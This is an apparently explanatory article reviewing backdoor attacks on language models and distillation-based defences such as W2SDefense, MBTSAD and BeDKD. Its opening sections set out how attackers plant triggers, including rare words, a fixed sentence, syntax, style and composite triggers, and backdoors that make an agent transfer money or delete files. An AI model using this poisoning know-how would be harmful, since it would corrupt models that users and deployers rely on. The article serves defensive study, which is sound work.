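# Removing backdoors from language models with little or no clean data: knowledge distillation and its limits

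## What a backdoor is, and what counts as clean data

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works about as well as one without a backdoor, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Removing it is difficult because the defender usually doesn't know the trigger, and most removal methods need many trusted examples. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need few or no trusted examples. Several of these use knowledge distillation, which trains one model to copy the outputs of another.

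An attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier that labels film reviews Positive or Negative. The attacker adds a harmless sentence, "I watched this 3D movie", to some of the training reviews and labels all of those Negative, even the favourable ones. The added sentence is the trigger, and each of these reviews is a poisoned example, which pairs the trigger with the output the attacker wants. A model that learns from them becomes a poisoned model. In *BeDKD*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran this attack on BERT, a small language model, using SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences. The poisoned model labelled every triggered test review Negative. On reviews without the trigger, it was right 91.62% of the time, compared with 91.97% for a model trained on untouched data.

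*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general recipe for planting a backdoor. Let x be an input, y the right output, and g(x, t) the same input with the trigger t applied. The attacker mixes pairs (g(x, t), y\*), where y\* is the output the attacker wants, into the ordinary pairs (x, y). Training minimises the usual loss over the whole mixture, −Σ log p(y | x, θ), where θ stands for the model's weights. Wu and colleagues describe the resulting model as having two learned mappings, a clean one from meaning to the correct label and a backdoor one from the trigger to the attacker's label. Removing the backdoor means breaking the backdoor mapping and leaving the clean one alone.

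An attacker has far more outputs to choose from when the model writes text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities. When "Quartz ledger:" appears before the question, the model agrees with whatever capital the user has suggested, right or wrong. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in an agent, a model that operates software tools. The backdoors made it transfer money or delete files when a trigger, such as a certain place name, appeared. An attacker needs few poisoned examples to do this. Iwahana and colleagues used 200 alongside 20,000 ordinary ones, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number required barely grows with the size of the model.

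### What a trigger can be

The oldest text triggers are rare words. Wu and colleagues insert "cf", "mn", "tq", "mb" or "bb" at random places in the text. A fixed sentence, like the one about the 3D movie, reads more naturally, but a defender could in principle still search for it.

Later attacks use triggers that have no fixed string to search for. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces the move from inserted tokens and sentences towards style and syntax. A syntactic trigger is a sentence pattern, such as a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase, as in "Although the plot is thin, the cast shines." The attacker rewrites reviews into that pattern, which then sets off the backdoor whatever the words are. A style trigger is a manner of writing. Wu and colleagues use poetry, while Iwahana and colleagues use the styles of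 the Bible and Shakespeare. The attacker can also have another language model paraphrase the text, so that the model's characteristic phrasing becomes the trigger. In one such attack included by Wu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 rewrites each poisoned example while keeping its meaning and sentiment.

A trigger can also have several parts that must appear together. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used two common words, putting "instantly" in the instruction and "frankly" in the message that the model had to classify by emotion. The backdoor was supposed to activate only when both words were in place. To teach the model this, the attackers added training examples that contained only part of the trigger, or the right words in the wrong places, and kept the correct answer. The model needed enough poisoned data to learn the distinction.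 With 1% of the messages poisoned, GPT-J-6B also gave the attacker's answer on 32.94% of inputs that contained only the instruction word. With 3% poisoned, that fell to 3.44%.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, such as reviews that really are negative. Every label is correct, so checking the labels by hand does not reveal the attack.

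### Counting successes and misfires

Three rates describe a backdoor and its removal. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 reviews, half of them positive, and the attacker's label is Negative. If the trigger sentence is added to the 500 positive reviews and the model labels 480 of them Negative, the attack success rate (ASR) is 480/500, or 96%. ASR excludes the negative reviews because Negative is already their correct label. If the model labels 910 of the 1,000 reviews correctly without the trigger, its clean accuracy (CACC) is 91%. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the attacker's behaviour still appears. If 30 of the 90 mistakes are positive reviews labelled Negative, the FTR is 30/500, or 6%. In the composite case, FTR is measured on inputs that contain part of the trigger, which is a harder test.

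FTR should be compared with the rate for a clean model, because a clean classifier also gets some positive reviews wrong. An FTR of 6% may therefore include ordinary errors, or consist entirely of them. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) sent 300 harmful requests to the chat model Llama 2 and several poisoned versions of it. The unpoisoned model complied with about 1% of them. One poisoned version, whose trigger was the word "SUDO", complied with 12.7% when no trigger was present, often enough for a user to notice. ASR needs a baseline too. In Huang and Zhao's emotion test, an unpoisoned LLaMA-7B gave the attacker's answer to 16.50% of the triggered messages.

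### Who is defending, and with what in hand

Iwahana and colleagues distinguish two situations. In one, the defender trains the model on data collected from outside and holds the whole training set. Some of the data may be poisoned, and the defender doesn't know which part. Holding the whole set is still a large advantage, because if there is a backdoor, the set contains inputs carrying the trigger. BeDKD is designed for this situation, as is *BhashaGuard* (2026), a defence for Hindi text models. *BhashaGuard* assumes there is no separate clean set and tries to find and delete the poisoned examples before retraining.

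In the other situation, the defender has only downloaded a finished model, perhaps from Hugging Face. Huang and Puri's team assume that this defender doesn't know the trigger or its general type, the malicious response, or how the attacker fine-tuned the model. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that the attacker may even have deleted the poisoned data. The defender can still fine-tune the model, but only on data they create themselves. If they also run the model for other people, they see live inputs, and one containing the trigger may eventually arrive. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) bases its defence on catching such inputs.

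Besides data, a method may assume that the defender knows something about the attack. Iwahana and colleagues assume throughout that the defender knows the attacker's goal, for example getting harmful answers to requests the model would normally refuse. A defender who doesn't know what the bad behaviour looks like is in a weaker position than either of the two above.

### How much clean data

Clean data means examples that the defender has good reason to believe carry no trigger and, where labels matter, are correctly labeled. That reason normally comes from knowing where the data originated. Inspection is a poor substitute, partly because of clean-label attacks and partly because poisoned examples can seem harmless when tested alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to produce a backdoor when a model trains only on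 that set, but reliably produce one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. A defender could therefore be badly wrong to declare a suspicious batch clean because fine-tuning a test model on it produced no visible backdoor.

Defences differ widely in how much clean data they need, and the most demanding require a large labelled set for the task. W2SDefense, from *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024), assumes the defender has a clean training set on which to train a trustworthy teacher model. When Wu and colleagues reran it for comparison, they used 100,000 film reviews for one task, 24,783 posts for another and 8,000 news items for a third.

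Other methods, including BeDKD, can work with a few hundred labelled examples. According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), defences that start after training usually use a small clean dataset and access to the model's weights.

The data can also be unlabelled. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) makes its removal data from ordinary educational web pages, using the original continuation of each passage as the target. Text from a different domain can replace task data, and so can generated text, with some loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried both on a task of detecting offensive posts. ASR after the defence was low in both cases, at 1.02% with human-written posts from another collection and 1.54% with text from GPT-4o, but accuracy was 81.67% with the human text and 79.42% with the generated text. They attribute the lower accuracy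 to repetitive sentence patterns in the generated text. In *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the suspect model generates answers with the suspicious parts of an image masked, and these replace the poisoned answers in the training set. This method needs access to the training set but no outside data.

In the most restrictive case, the defender has only the model's weights. They can still prune the model, which deletes some of the weights, or quantise it, which stores the weights at lower precision. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, tried both on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with backdoors that made it refuse harmless requests. The backdoors still worked after either method, but the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over five attacks, fell from 82.01%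 to 65.81% with pruning and to 43.56% with 4-bit quantisation.

Methods described as needing no clean data often fall in the middle of this range. Li and Kim do without a "clean reference", by which they mean a clean model. Their method still trains several deliberately poisoned and clean variants of the suspect model on samples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and then repairs the suspect model with about 200 clean samples. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) describes its defence as "knowledge-free" because it requires no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's output. It still trains on benign data, and its detection step compares the suspect model with a clean baseline model. These requirements are reasonable, but a defender might not be able to meet them, and the labels obscure them.

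### Why clean examples may not be enough

Fine-tuning the poisoned model on whatever clean data is available is the obvious remedy, but it may leave the backdoor in place. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the examples supplied. If none of them contains the trigger, the loss doesn't measure what the model does when the trigger appears, so nothing directly corrects that behavior. The poisoned model also handles clean examples well already, so the loss is small and the weights change little. Fine-tuning therefore removes the backdoor only if fitting the clean examples happens to change the weights that carry it.

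Fine-tuning on clean data often doesn't change the weights enough to remove the backdoor. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned BERT models, assuming 20% clean data was available, and the average attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2 fell only from 95.95% to 66.53%. Li and Kim fully fine-tuned the refusing Llama 2 model on 200 clean samples, and average ASR stayed at 82.66%. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned LLaMA3 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest, and ASR for the 3D-movie sentence stayed at 99.89%. They attribute this to the small number of parameters LoRA updates.

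That explanation is probably incomplete. Li and Kim also tested backdoors contained in a LoRA adapter. With the same 200 samples, fine-tuning the adapter cut average ASR for sentiment-steering backdoors from 28.16% to 10.62%, while full fine-tuning had no effect. The adapter runs used a learning rate twenty times higher, so how far the relevant weights move may matter more than how many can change. Some backdoors are also fragile. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning completely removed the effect of a plain word trigger in Qwen2.5-1.5B and left under 5% of it in LLaMA3.2-1B, while a variant of the same attack kept up to 91% of its strength in the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B. A removal method should get credit only for what it achieves beyond this forgetting, so *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* includes a control model trained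 on the same kind of text without triggers.

### Knowledge distillation

An ordinary label identifies only the correct answer. Distillation instead trains a model, the student, to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, assigns to all the possible answers. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the method under that name, as a way to compress large models into small ones.

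A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit zᵢ. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher T flattens the probabilities and makes the small ones easier to see. Suppose the teacher's logits for a review are 4 for Negative and 0 for Positive, and the student's are 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Teacher (Negative, Positive) | Student (Negative, Positive) | KL divergence |
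|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.982, 0.018 | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.241 |
| T = 2 | 0.881, 0.119 | 0.622, 0.378 | 0.168 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), which measures how far the student's probabilities q are from the teacher's p and is zero when they match. At T = 2 it is 0.881 × ln(0.881/0.622) + 0.119 × ln(0.119/0.378), or 0.168. Training changes the student's weights to reduce this divergence, which is the distillation loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each student logit is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. For Negative, this is (0.622 − 0.881)/2 ≈ −0.13, so training raises that logit and lowers the other. Because the slopes shrink roughly as 1/T², Hinton and colleagues multiply the distillation loss by T² when they combine it with an ordinary loss on correct labels. Zhao and colleagues do the same, and add a term that pulls the student's internal features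 towards the teacher's.

For a model that writes text, the same calculation runs at every position, over all possible next tokens. De Muri and colleagues distinguish this from two other forms of distillation. In one, the student trains only on text the teacher has written. In the other, it matches the teacher's internal features. The inputs used for matching are called the transfer set. They need no labels, since the teacher supplies the targets. If teacher and student start as copies of the same model, the procedure is called self-distillation.

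A student can learn from its teacher about inputs that are missing from the transfer set. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the teacher's probabilities on other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like. A poisoned teacher could pass on a backdoor in the same way, through reviews that never mention a 3D movie. This may be less likely when the trigger is a nonsense word like "cf", which resembles little in ordinary text, whereas a 3 shares its curves with the 8s and 5s that stayed in the transfer set.

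## Distilling from a trusted teacher

If a student can learn from its teacher about inputs missing from the transfer set, a defender can try to use that effect to repair a poisoned model. The poisoned model becomes the student, and the teacher is a model that doesn't respond to the trigger. The defender trains the student to imitate the teacher on clean inputs, hoping that this also weakens the backdoor even though the trigger never appears in training. These methods differ mainly in where the teacher comes from and how much of its internal processing the student has to copy.

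### A fine-tuned copy as the teacher

This approach began with image classifiers, where a trigger can be as simple as a 3 × 3 checkerboard in the corner of a picture. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) made the teacher by copying the poisoned model, fine-tuning the copy on 5% of the clean training data and freezing it. They then trained the original poisoned model, as the student, on the same clean images.

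Besides learning the correct labels, the student has to match the teacher's attention maps. Each layer of an image model produces a stack of grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly some feature appears at each position in the image. Li and colleagues collapse the stack into a single map by squaring the activations and adding them up across the channels:

A(F) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²

If a layer has two channels, with activations of 3 and 1 at some position, the map's value there is 3² + 1² = 10. Squaring gives large activations more weight, so the map shows which parts of the picture the layer responds to most. The layer's loss is the distance between the teacher's map and the student's, after scaling each to length one. Training minimizes the usual classification loss plus β times the sum of these distances.

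Across six attacks, distillation lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.04% to 7.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. Fine-tuning alone left ASR at 37.36%. The teacher was also made by fine-tuning, so it was far from clean, yet the student ended up with much less of the backdoor than the teacher had.

Li and colleagues say that matching attention maps works better than matching raw activations because the maps combine channels. Clean images barely activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so matching activations one at a time does little to change those neurons. Against the checkerboard trigger, matching raw activations left the attack success rate at 98.44%, while matching attention maps reduced it to 3.81%. They also argue that the maps pass a training signal to backdoor neurons that clean images don't activate at all, but a neuron at exactly zero gets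 no signal because the squared activation, F², has zero slope there. A weakly active neuron does get a small signal, which may be enough.

A student trained for too long can also overfit to its partly purified teacher, which began to happen in runs of 20 epochs (passes through the data). Li and colleagues recommend stopping once accuracy on held-out clean images levels off, at around the fifth epoch.

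Later tests were less favourable. In *NT-ML*, Huo and Wolter (2025) ran the method on a different network, again with 5% clean data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, distillation added almost nothing to plain fine-tuning: average ASR was 11.97% with distillation and 13.19% with fine-tuning alone. On a set of traffic signs, the average after distillation was 25.06%, and one attack with a nearly invisible trigger still succeeded 63.85% of the time. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) also report that the method leaves a noticeable ASR and lowers accuracy. Both groups were proposing competing defences, so they had some incentive to find its weak points. Even so, the original 7.22% looks better than the method's typical result.

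### A small model teaches a large one

A teacher made from the poisoned model starts out with the backdoor. W2SDefense, by Zhao and colleagues, avoids this by using BERT, a separate and far smaller model, as the teacher. The student is a poisoned large language model such as LLaMA3. "W2S" stands for "weak-to-strong", because a weaker model guides a stronger one. The defender first fine-tunes all of BERT's weights on clean examples of the task. As long as the defender's copy of BERT has no backdoor to begin with, the teacher has none to pass on.

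The two models represent text with vectors of different lengths. The base version of BERT uses 768 numbers, and the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 uses 4,096. W2SDefense therefore includes a linear layer, which multiplies one vector by a matrix to give it the same length as the other. The student then trains on clean data, with the teacher frozen, to reduce a loss with three parts:

L = α · CE(y, q) + β · T² · KL(p ‖ q) + γ · d(h_S, h_T)

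The cross-entropy term, CE, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student assigns to the correct label y. The KL term compares the teacher's softened probabilities p with the student's, q. The last term is the distance between the student's features h_S and the teacher's features h_T, once they have the same length. The weights α, β and γ set the balance between the three terms.

W2SDefense trains only the weights that LoRA adds to the student. For each weight matrix W that LoRA adapts, it adds two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. The rank is the number of rows in A, which is also the number of columns in B. Zhao and colleagues use a rank of 512, though values between 8 and 64 are more common. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A and B then hold about 4.2 million numbers in total, a quarter as many as W. This gives the student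 much more room to change than it would have at a more common LoRA rank.

On SST-2, with a rare word as the trigger, W2SDefense cut LLaMA3's ASR from 99.78% to 2.20%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.05% to 95.83%. A model with 96% accuracy misclassifies about 4% of ordinary reviews, so an ASR of 2.20% is roughly what a model with no backdoor would have. The defence seems to have removed the backdoor, as far as this test can detect.

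Clean labels alone probably don't explain the result, since LoRA fine-tuning without a teacher left the 3D-movie backdoor in place. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the loss in turn and found that the feature term accounted for most of the effect. They tested the defence on three large language models against several attacks. The appendix extends the method to text generation and reasoning, and in the reasoning test the defence left ASR at about 3.1%.

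Matching features works surprisingly well here, given that matching raw activations failed for Li and colleagues. This may be because their teacher was a lightly altered copy of the student, so the two already had similar activations on clean images and there was little to correct. BERT's features don't particularly resemble LLaMA3's, so matching them must force large changes. If so, some of the benefit may come from disturbing the student's weights rather than from what BERT has learned about the task. One way to test this would be to use a teacher whose features are just as different from LLaMA3's but carry no information about sentiment.

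### Does the theory show that the student forgets?

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, based on the information bottleneck. This is the idea that a good internal representation Z of an input X keeps what is needed to predict the answer Y and discards the rest. Formally, it maximises

I(Z; Y) − λ · I(X; Z)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one variable tells you about another, and λ sets how strongly to compress. The word "cf" says nothing about whether a reviewer liked a film, so a representation compressed in this way has no reason to keep it. On this view, aligning the student with a clean teacher should make it drop the trigger. Zhao and colleagues state the corollary that is supposed to establish this, but they don't prove it.

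None of the three terms in the loss is I(X; Z), so training doesn't directly compress the representation. The defender also computes all three terms on text without the trigger, so the loss, like that of clean fine-tuning, doesn't penalize wrong answers on text with the trigger. A student that matches BERT perfectly on every clean review but still outputs Negative when "cf" appears has the same loss as one without the backdoor.

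Measuring mutual information on the same data doesn't help either. If the trigger never occurs in the data, no model's representations, including the poisoned model's, contain information about whether it is present. The backdoor must therefore disappear because of the path the weights take during training or the way the student generalises from clean text to triggered text, and neither follows from the bottleneck objective. According to the abstract, the analysis suggests only that the method "has the potential" to help the student unlearn, which is about as much as the argument supports. The analysis is a reason to try the method, but the evidence of forgetting is the measured fall in ASR.

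### When the original weights are missing

Some defences for language models use the clean pretrained weights that the attacker started from. Fine-mixing, for example, blends those weights with the poisoned ones and then fine-tunes the mixture on clean data. *MBTSAD* (Ding, Niu and Yi, 2025) considers a defender who can't do this. The poisoned model may have been pruned, given a modified architecture or distilled into a smaller size, so no public weights fit it. The method returns to using a copy of the poisoned model as the teacher, but does more damage to its backdoor first.

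Token splitting damages a clean sentence by cutting some of its words in two at random points. For example, "a stirring, funny film" becomes "a st irring, fu nny film", and the label stays the same. The defender makes three such versions of each clean example and retrains a copy of the poisoned model on them. The defender then uses the split text to distill from this copy, the teacher, into the original poisoned model, the student.

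The distillation follows Li and colleagues, but attention has a different meaning in a language model. Each layer of BERT has several attention heads, and each head produces a matrix showing how much every token draws on every other. Ding and colleagues square these matrices, sum them across heads, scale the result and measure the distance between the teacher's result and the student's. They add this distance to a classification loss and a term that matches the two models' hidden states, the vectors that BERT passes from layer to layer.

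They tested the method on BERT with 20% of the clean training data (about 13,500 examples for SST-2). All three attacks used words as triggers. BadNets plants the backdoor by ordinary training on poisoned examples, layer weight poisoning (LWP) targets the lower layers of the network, and embedding poisoning (EP) changes only a single word's vector. The table gives ASR in per cent.

| Attack and dataset | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Token splitting only | MBTSAD | Fine-mixing |
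|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, SST-2 | 89.88 | 65.02 | 33.38 | 9.65 | 15.79 |
| LWP, SST-2 | 94.41 | 93.43 | 25.98 | 15.90 | 12.39 |
| EP, SST-2 | 95.17 | 93.78 | 38.38 | 12.83 | 11.18 |
| BadNets, IMDb | 89.94 | 85.77 | 38.46 | 17.24 | 9.10 |
| LWP, IMDb | 95.50 | 95.47 | 30.80 | 16.26 | 7.56 |
| EP, IMDb | 98.66 | 84.03 | 40.15 | 9.64 | 9.30 |

In the embedding attack, the backdoor is in the trigger word's vector, which clean fine-tuning doesn't change if the word never occurs in the clean data. Token splitting works far better, perhaps because it teaches the later layers to give less weight to strange fragments. Retraining on clean sentences with a made-up trigger, "cb", added to them still left ASR at 93.75% for LWP and 93.53% for EP.

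Ding and colleagues attribute the effect of splitting to how unusual the resulting text is. Splitting raised the poisoned model's loss more than any other alteration they compared. Their experiments did not test whether it would also work on sentence, syntax or style triggers. Broken words look rather like "cf", but they don't look like a subordinate clause or a passage in the style of the Bible.

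As with the image models, the student has a weaker backdoor than its teacher. Distillation lowers ASR from 26–40% to 10–17%. The lower end is close to the error rate of an ordinary BERT classifier, but the 17% on IMDb is well above the model's error rate of about 7% on clean reviews. Fine-mixing has a lower ASR than MBTSAD in five of the six rows, so the original weights are still useful. MBTSAD keeps more clean accuracy in all six, by 0.55 to 1.83 percentage points.

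The hidden-state term seems to matter more than the attention term, despite the method's name. On SST-2, removing the hidden-state term raised ASR to 32.68%, 25.11% and 45.72% for the three attacks, while removing the attention term gave 17.43%, 16.67% and 36.84%. Results on IMDb were mixed, and for BadNets the version without the attention term did slightly better than the full method. These results and Zhao and colleagues' ablation suggest that much of the benefit in language models comes from matching internal features in general.

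A more serious problem is that Ding and colleagues chose different loss weights for each attack. A real defender doesn't know which attack they face and can't measure ASR without the trigger, so they have no obvious way to choose the weights. Li and colleagues also varied β from attack to attack, but they suggest raising it until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level, which requires only clean data. MBTSAD has no similar rule, so its figures show what the method can do when someone has tuned it well.

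### What the defender has to trust

W2SDefense has the defender trust a small model instead of a large one. This is often a good trade because a defender can get BERT from its original publisher and retrain all of its weights, which would take a lot of compute for LLaMA3. But anyone who can tamper with the teacher can use it to attack the student. Zhao and colleagues' related work includes an attack, also led by Zhao, that uses a poisoned small model as the teacher.

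A backdoored teacher might look normal. *BackWeak* (2025) describes a backdoor that an attacker encodes in slight shifts in the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs, which the student learns along with everything else. Heavy fine-tuning or feature alignment tends to destroy these shifts, so the attack would probably not work well against W2SDefense, which retrains the whole teacher on clean data before using it. The risk would be greater if the defender used a teacher that was already fine-tuned for the task and did not retrain it.

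The teacher also has to be good enough at the task, because a weak one can remove the backdoor but lower the student's accuracy on clean data. Li and colleagues trained image teachers from scratch on 5% of the clean data. One that was smaller than the student reached only 63.78% accuracy. Distilling from it still cut the checkerboard trigger's ASR from 100% to 4.68%, but the student's clean accuracy fell from 85.65% to 78.36%. With a fine-tuned copy as the teacher, it fell only to 81.17%.

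Sentiment classification hardly tests this limit. A clean BERT gets about 92% on SST-2, not far behind LLaMA3, and the correct labels in the loss help the student stay ahead of its teacher. On a task that BERT can't do, the KL and feature terms would train the student towards bad answers. For text generation, the two models also need to share a vocabulary before their next-token probabilities can be compared directly. A general assistant does many tasks, and distilling on film reviews might not affect a backdoor that appears only when the model writes code.

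W2SDefense also requires clean data. The attacker poisons the model using other collections of film reviews, such as IMDb, while the defender holds the clean training set for the target task. Anyone with that set could deploy the fine-tuned BERT instead. For SST-2, the procedure lets the defender keep using LLaMA3, which is about four points more accurate. This may well be worthwhile, especially where the gap between the models is larger, but it is a narrower benefit than rescuing a model that has no substitute.

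Clean data from a related task may not work as well. When Wu and colleagues reran W2SDefense as a baseline, with BERT as both teacher and student, average ASR was 27.25% for film reviews and 17.61% for offensive posts, where the clean data came from other datasets, and 3.34% for news topics, where it came from the task's own dataset. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the film-review defence had by far the most clean examples and did worst, so a large amount of clean data is evidently not enough on its own.

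Methods that use a copy as the teacher need less clean data, though they also work less well when it is scarce. Li and colleagues brought average ASR close to zero with 20% of the clean training images, but with 1% it was still 35.93%, and clean accuracy had fallen by 4.69 points.

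## Finding poisoned examples with a directional mapping module

A defender who has the poisoned training set can use it along with clean text. BeDKD first finds some of the poisoned examples in that set. It uses a directional mapping module (DMM), a copy of the poisoned model that the defender retrains until it handles ordinary text badly but still responds to the trigger. If the copy and the original give nearly the same answer on a training example, that example is probably poisoned.

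Wu and colleagues posted the first preprint in August 2025 and presented the work at AAAI, a large AI conference, in January 2026. The method stayed the same, but in the title "dynamic knowledge distillation" became "adversarial knowledge distillation", and "directional mapping modulator" became "directional mapping module".

BeDKD needs the poisoned model, the suspect training set and about 320 labelled clean examples per class. SST-2 has two classes, so that is 640 reviews, just under 1% of the 67,349 in the training set. MBTSAD used about 13,500 on the same task. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's target label. BeDKD uses the module to find 32 poisoned examples, which a second stage uses to remove the backdoor.

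### Why wrong labels expose a backdoor

The idea comes from work on image and malware classifiers. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) proposed "confusion training" in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*. The defender trains a model on both the poisoned dataset and a small set of clean examples with random labels, which are weighted much more heavily in the loss. The random labels prevent the model from learning the link between ordinary features and correct labels, but it still learns the link between the trigger and the attacker's label because the trigger doesn't appear in the clean examples. After training, the model still predicts the given labels of some examples in the poisoned dataset, and most of these examples are poisoned.

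A defender can do something similar without the poisoned dataset. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) copied a finished image model and retrained the copy for one epoch on clean images, each labeled as the next class in the list. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the copy's accuracy on clean images fell by about 50 percentage points, while its attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed. With a rate ten times higher, both fell to nearly zero.

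Xie and colleagues used the copy fine-tuned on wrong labels to screen inputs to a running system. They measured the detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one (random guessing gives 50%). When they added a second copy, fine-tuned on correct labels, the detector averaged 99.0% over twelve attacks. With fewer clean images, the second copy became less useful, but the first still scored around 95% on its own. With a suitably small learning rate, a single clean image was enough to push clean accuracy some way below ASR, so breaking the clean mapping takes far less data than teaching a model the task.

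The method had also been tried on text before BeDKD. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector called PSIM. The researchers gave random labels to every example in a clean training set and trained the poisoned model on it with P-tuning, which adds a few trainable prompt vectors. The resulting model's confidence falls to around 50% on a clean review but stays high on one containing the trigger, so PSIM rejects any input for which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold.

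PSIM worked better against rare-word triggers than against sentence triggers. On a BERT classifier of film reviews that its owner had fine-tuned with LoRA, it cut ASR from 99.70% to 7.92% with a rare-word trigger, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. With the 3D-movie sentence as the trigger, it cut ASR from 100% to 17.82%. Clean accuracy fell by six points in that case, presumably because the filter rejected many ordinary reviews. PSIM also needs far more clean data than BeDKD.

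These methods have to damage the clean mapping without damaging the backdoor. Xie and colleagues use a small learning rate, PSIM trains very few weights, and BeDKD adds a term to the loss.

### Training the copy

The defender copies the poisoned model, including its weights, and changes the label of every clean example to a wrong one. For example, a favourable review is relabelled Negative and an unfavourable one Positive. With more than two classes, the choice of wrong label may not matter much. Xie and colleagues tried the next class, a random wrong class and an even spread over all the wrong classes, and found them similarly effective.

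The copy then trains on the flipped examples for 20 epochs, with the original poisoned model frozen as its teacher. The hard loss is the usual cross-entropy, calculated against the flipped label y′:

L_hard = −Σₓ log DMM(y′ | x)

The soft loss keeps the copy close to the original:

L_soft = −Σₓ Σᵧ p_T(y | x) · log q_T(y | x) + mean (H_t(x) − H_s(x))²

Here p_T and q_T are the probabilities that the original and the copy assign at temperature T, and H_t and H_s are their last hidden states. Wu and colleagues call the first part a KL divergence. As they write it, it is a cross-entropy, which is larger than the KL divergence by an amount that depends only on the frozen teacher. The difference has no effect on training. The total is

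L_DMM = α · L_hard + (1 − α) · L_soft

with α = 0.3 and T = 1.5.

Both losses use the same clean examples, and they pull the copy in opposite directions. Take a favourable review that the original rates 0.95 Positive. The hard loss pushes the copy's figure towards 0, and the soft loss pulls it back towards 0.95. The balance point is easy to estimate if we leave out the hidden states. At T = 1.5 the teacher's 0.95 softens to 0.877. Let d be the copy's Positive logit minus its Negative logit, and let σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) be its probability for Positive. The slope of the total loss with respect to d is

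0.3 · σ(d) + (0.7/1.5) · (σ(d/1.5) − 0.877)

This is zero at d ≈ 0.17, where the copy scores the review about 0.54 Positive. The hidden-state term would probably keep the copy a little closer to the original. So even though the labels are fully reversed, the copy should score ordinary reviews near 0.5, much like a model trained on random labels.

Neither loss uses triggered examples, so the soft loss can protect the backdoor only indirectly, by limiting how far the copy moves from its starting point. The teacher and the copy are identical at the start, so the feature term begins at zero and grows only as the copy changes. In W2SDefense, the teacher is very different from the student, so a similar term probably forces large changes. Matching features can therefore help remove or preserve a backdoor, depending on the teacher.

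### Comparing the copy with the original

The defender next runs both models on the suspect training set and measures how much the probabilities differ on each example. Wu and colleagues call this the mean error of probability distributions (MEPD):

MEPD(x) = (1/|Y|) · Σᵧ |f(y | x) − DMM(y | x)|

where f is the original poisoned model and |Y| is the number of classes. An example with an MEPD below a threshold γ counts as poisoned. The table shows some made-up cases with γ = 0.1. Probabilities are for Positive, then Negative.

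| Review | Original | Copy | MEPD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, answer reversed | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.15, 0.85 | 0.80 | Keep as clean |
| Clean, copy undecided | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.54, 0.46 | 0.41 | Keep as clean |
| With trigger | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.04, 0.96 | 0.03 | Flag as poisoned |

The calculation is (|0.95 − 0.15| + |0.05 − 0.85|)/2 = 0.80 for the first review and (0.03 + 0.03)/2 = 0.03 for the last. It uses only the two models' outputs, not the given label.

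Raising the threshold catches more poisoned examples but also wrongly flags more clean ones. On SST-2, Wu and colleagues found that thresholds from 0.05 to 0.25 worked reasonably well and that 0.1 gave the best balance. That range fits the estimate above. If the copy gives both labels roughly equal probability on most clean reviews, their MEPD should be around 0.4, well above that of triggered reviews.

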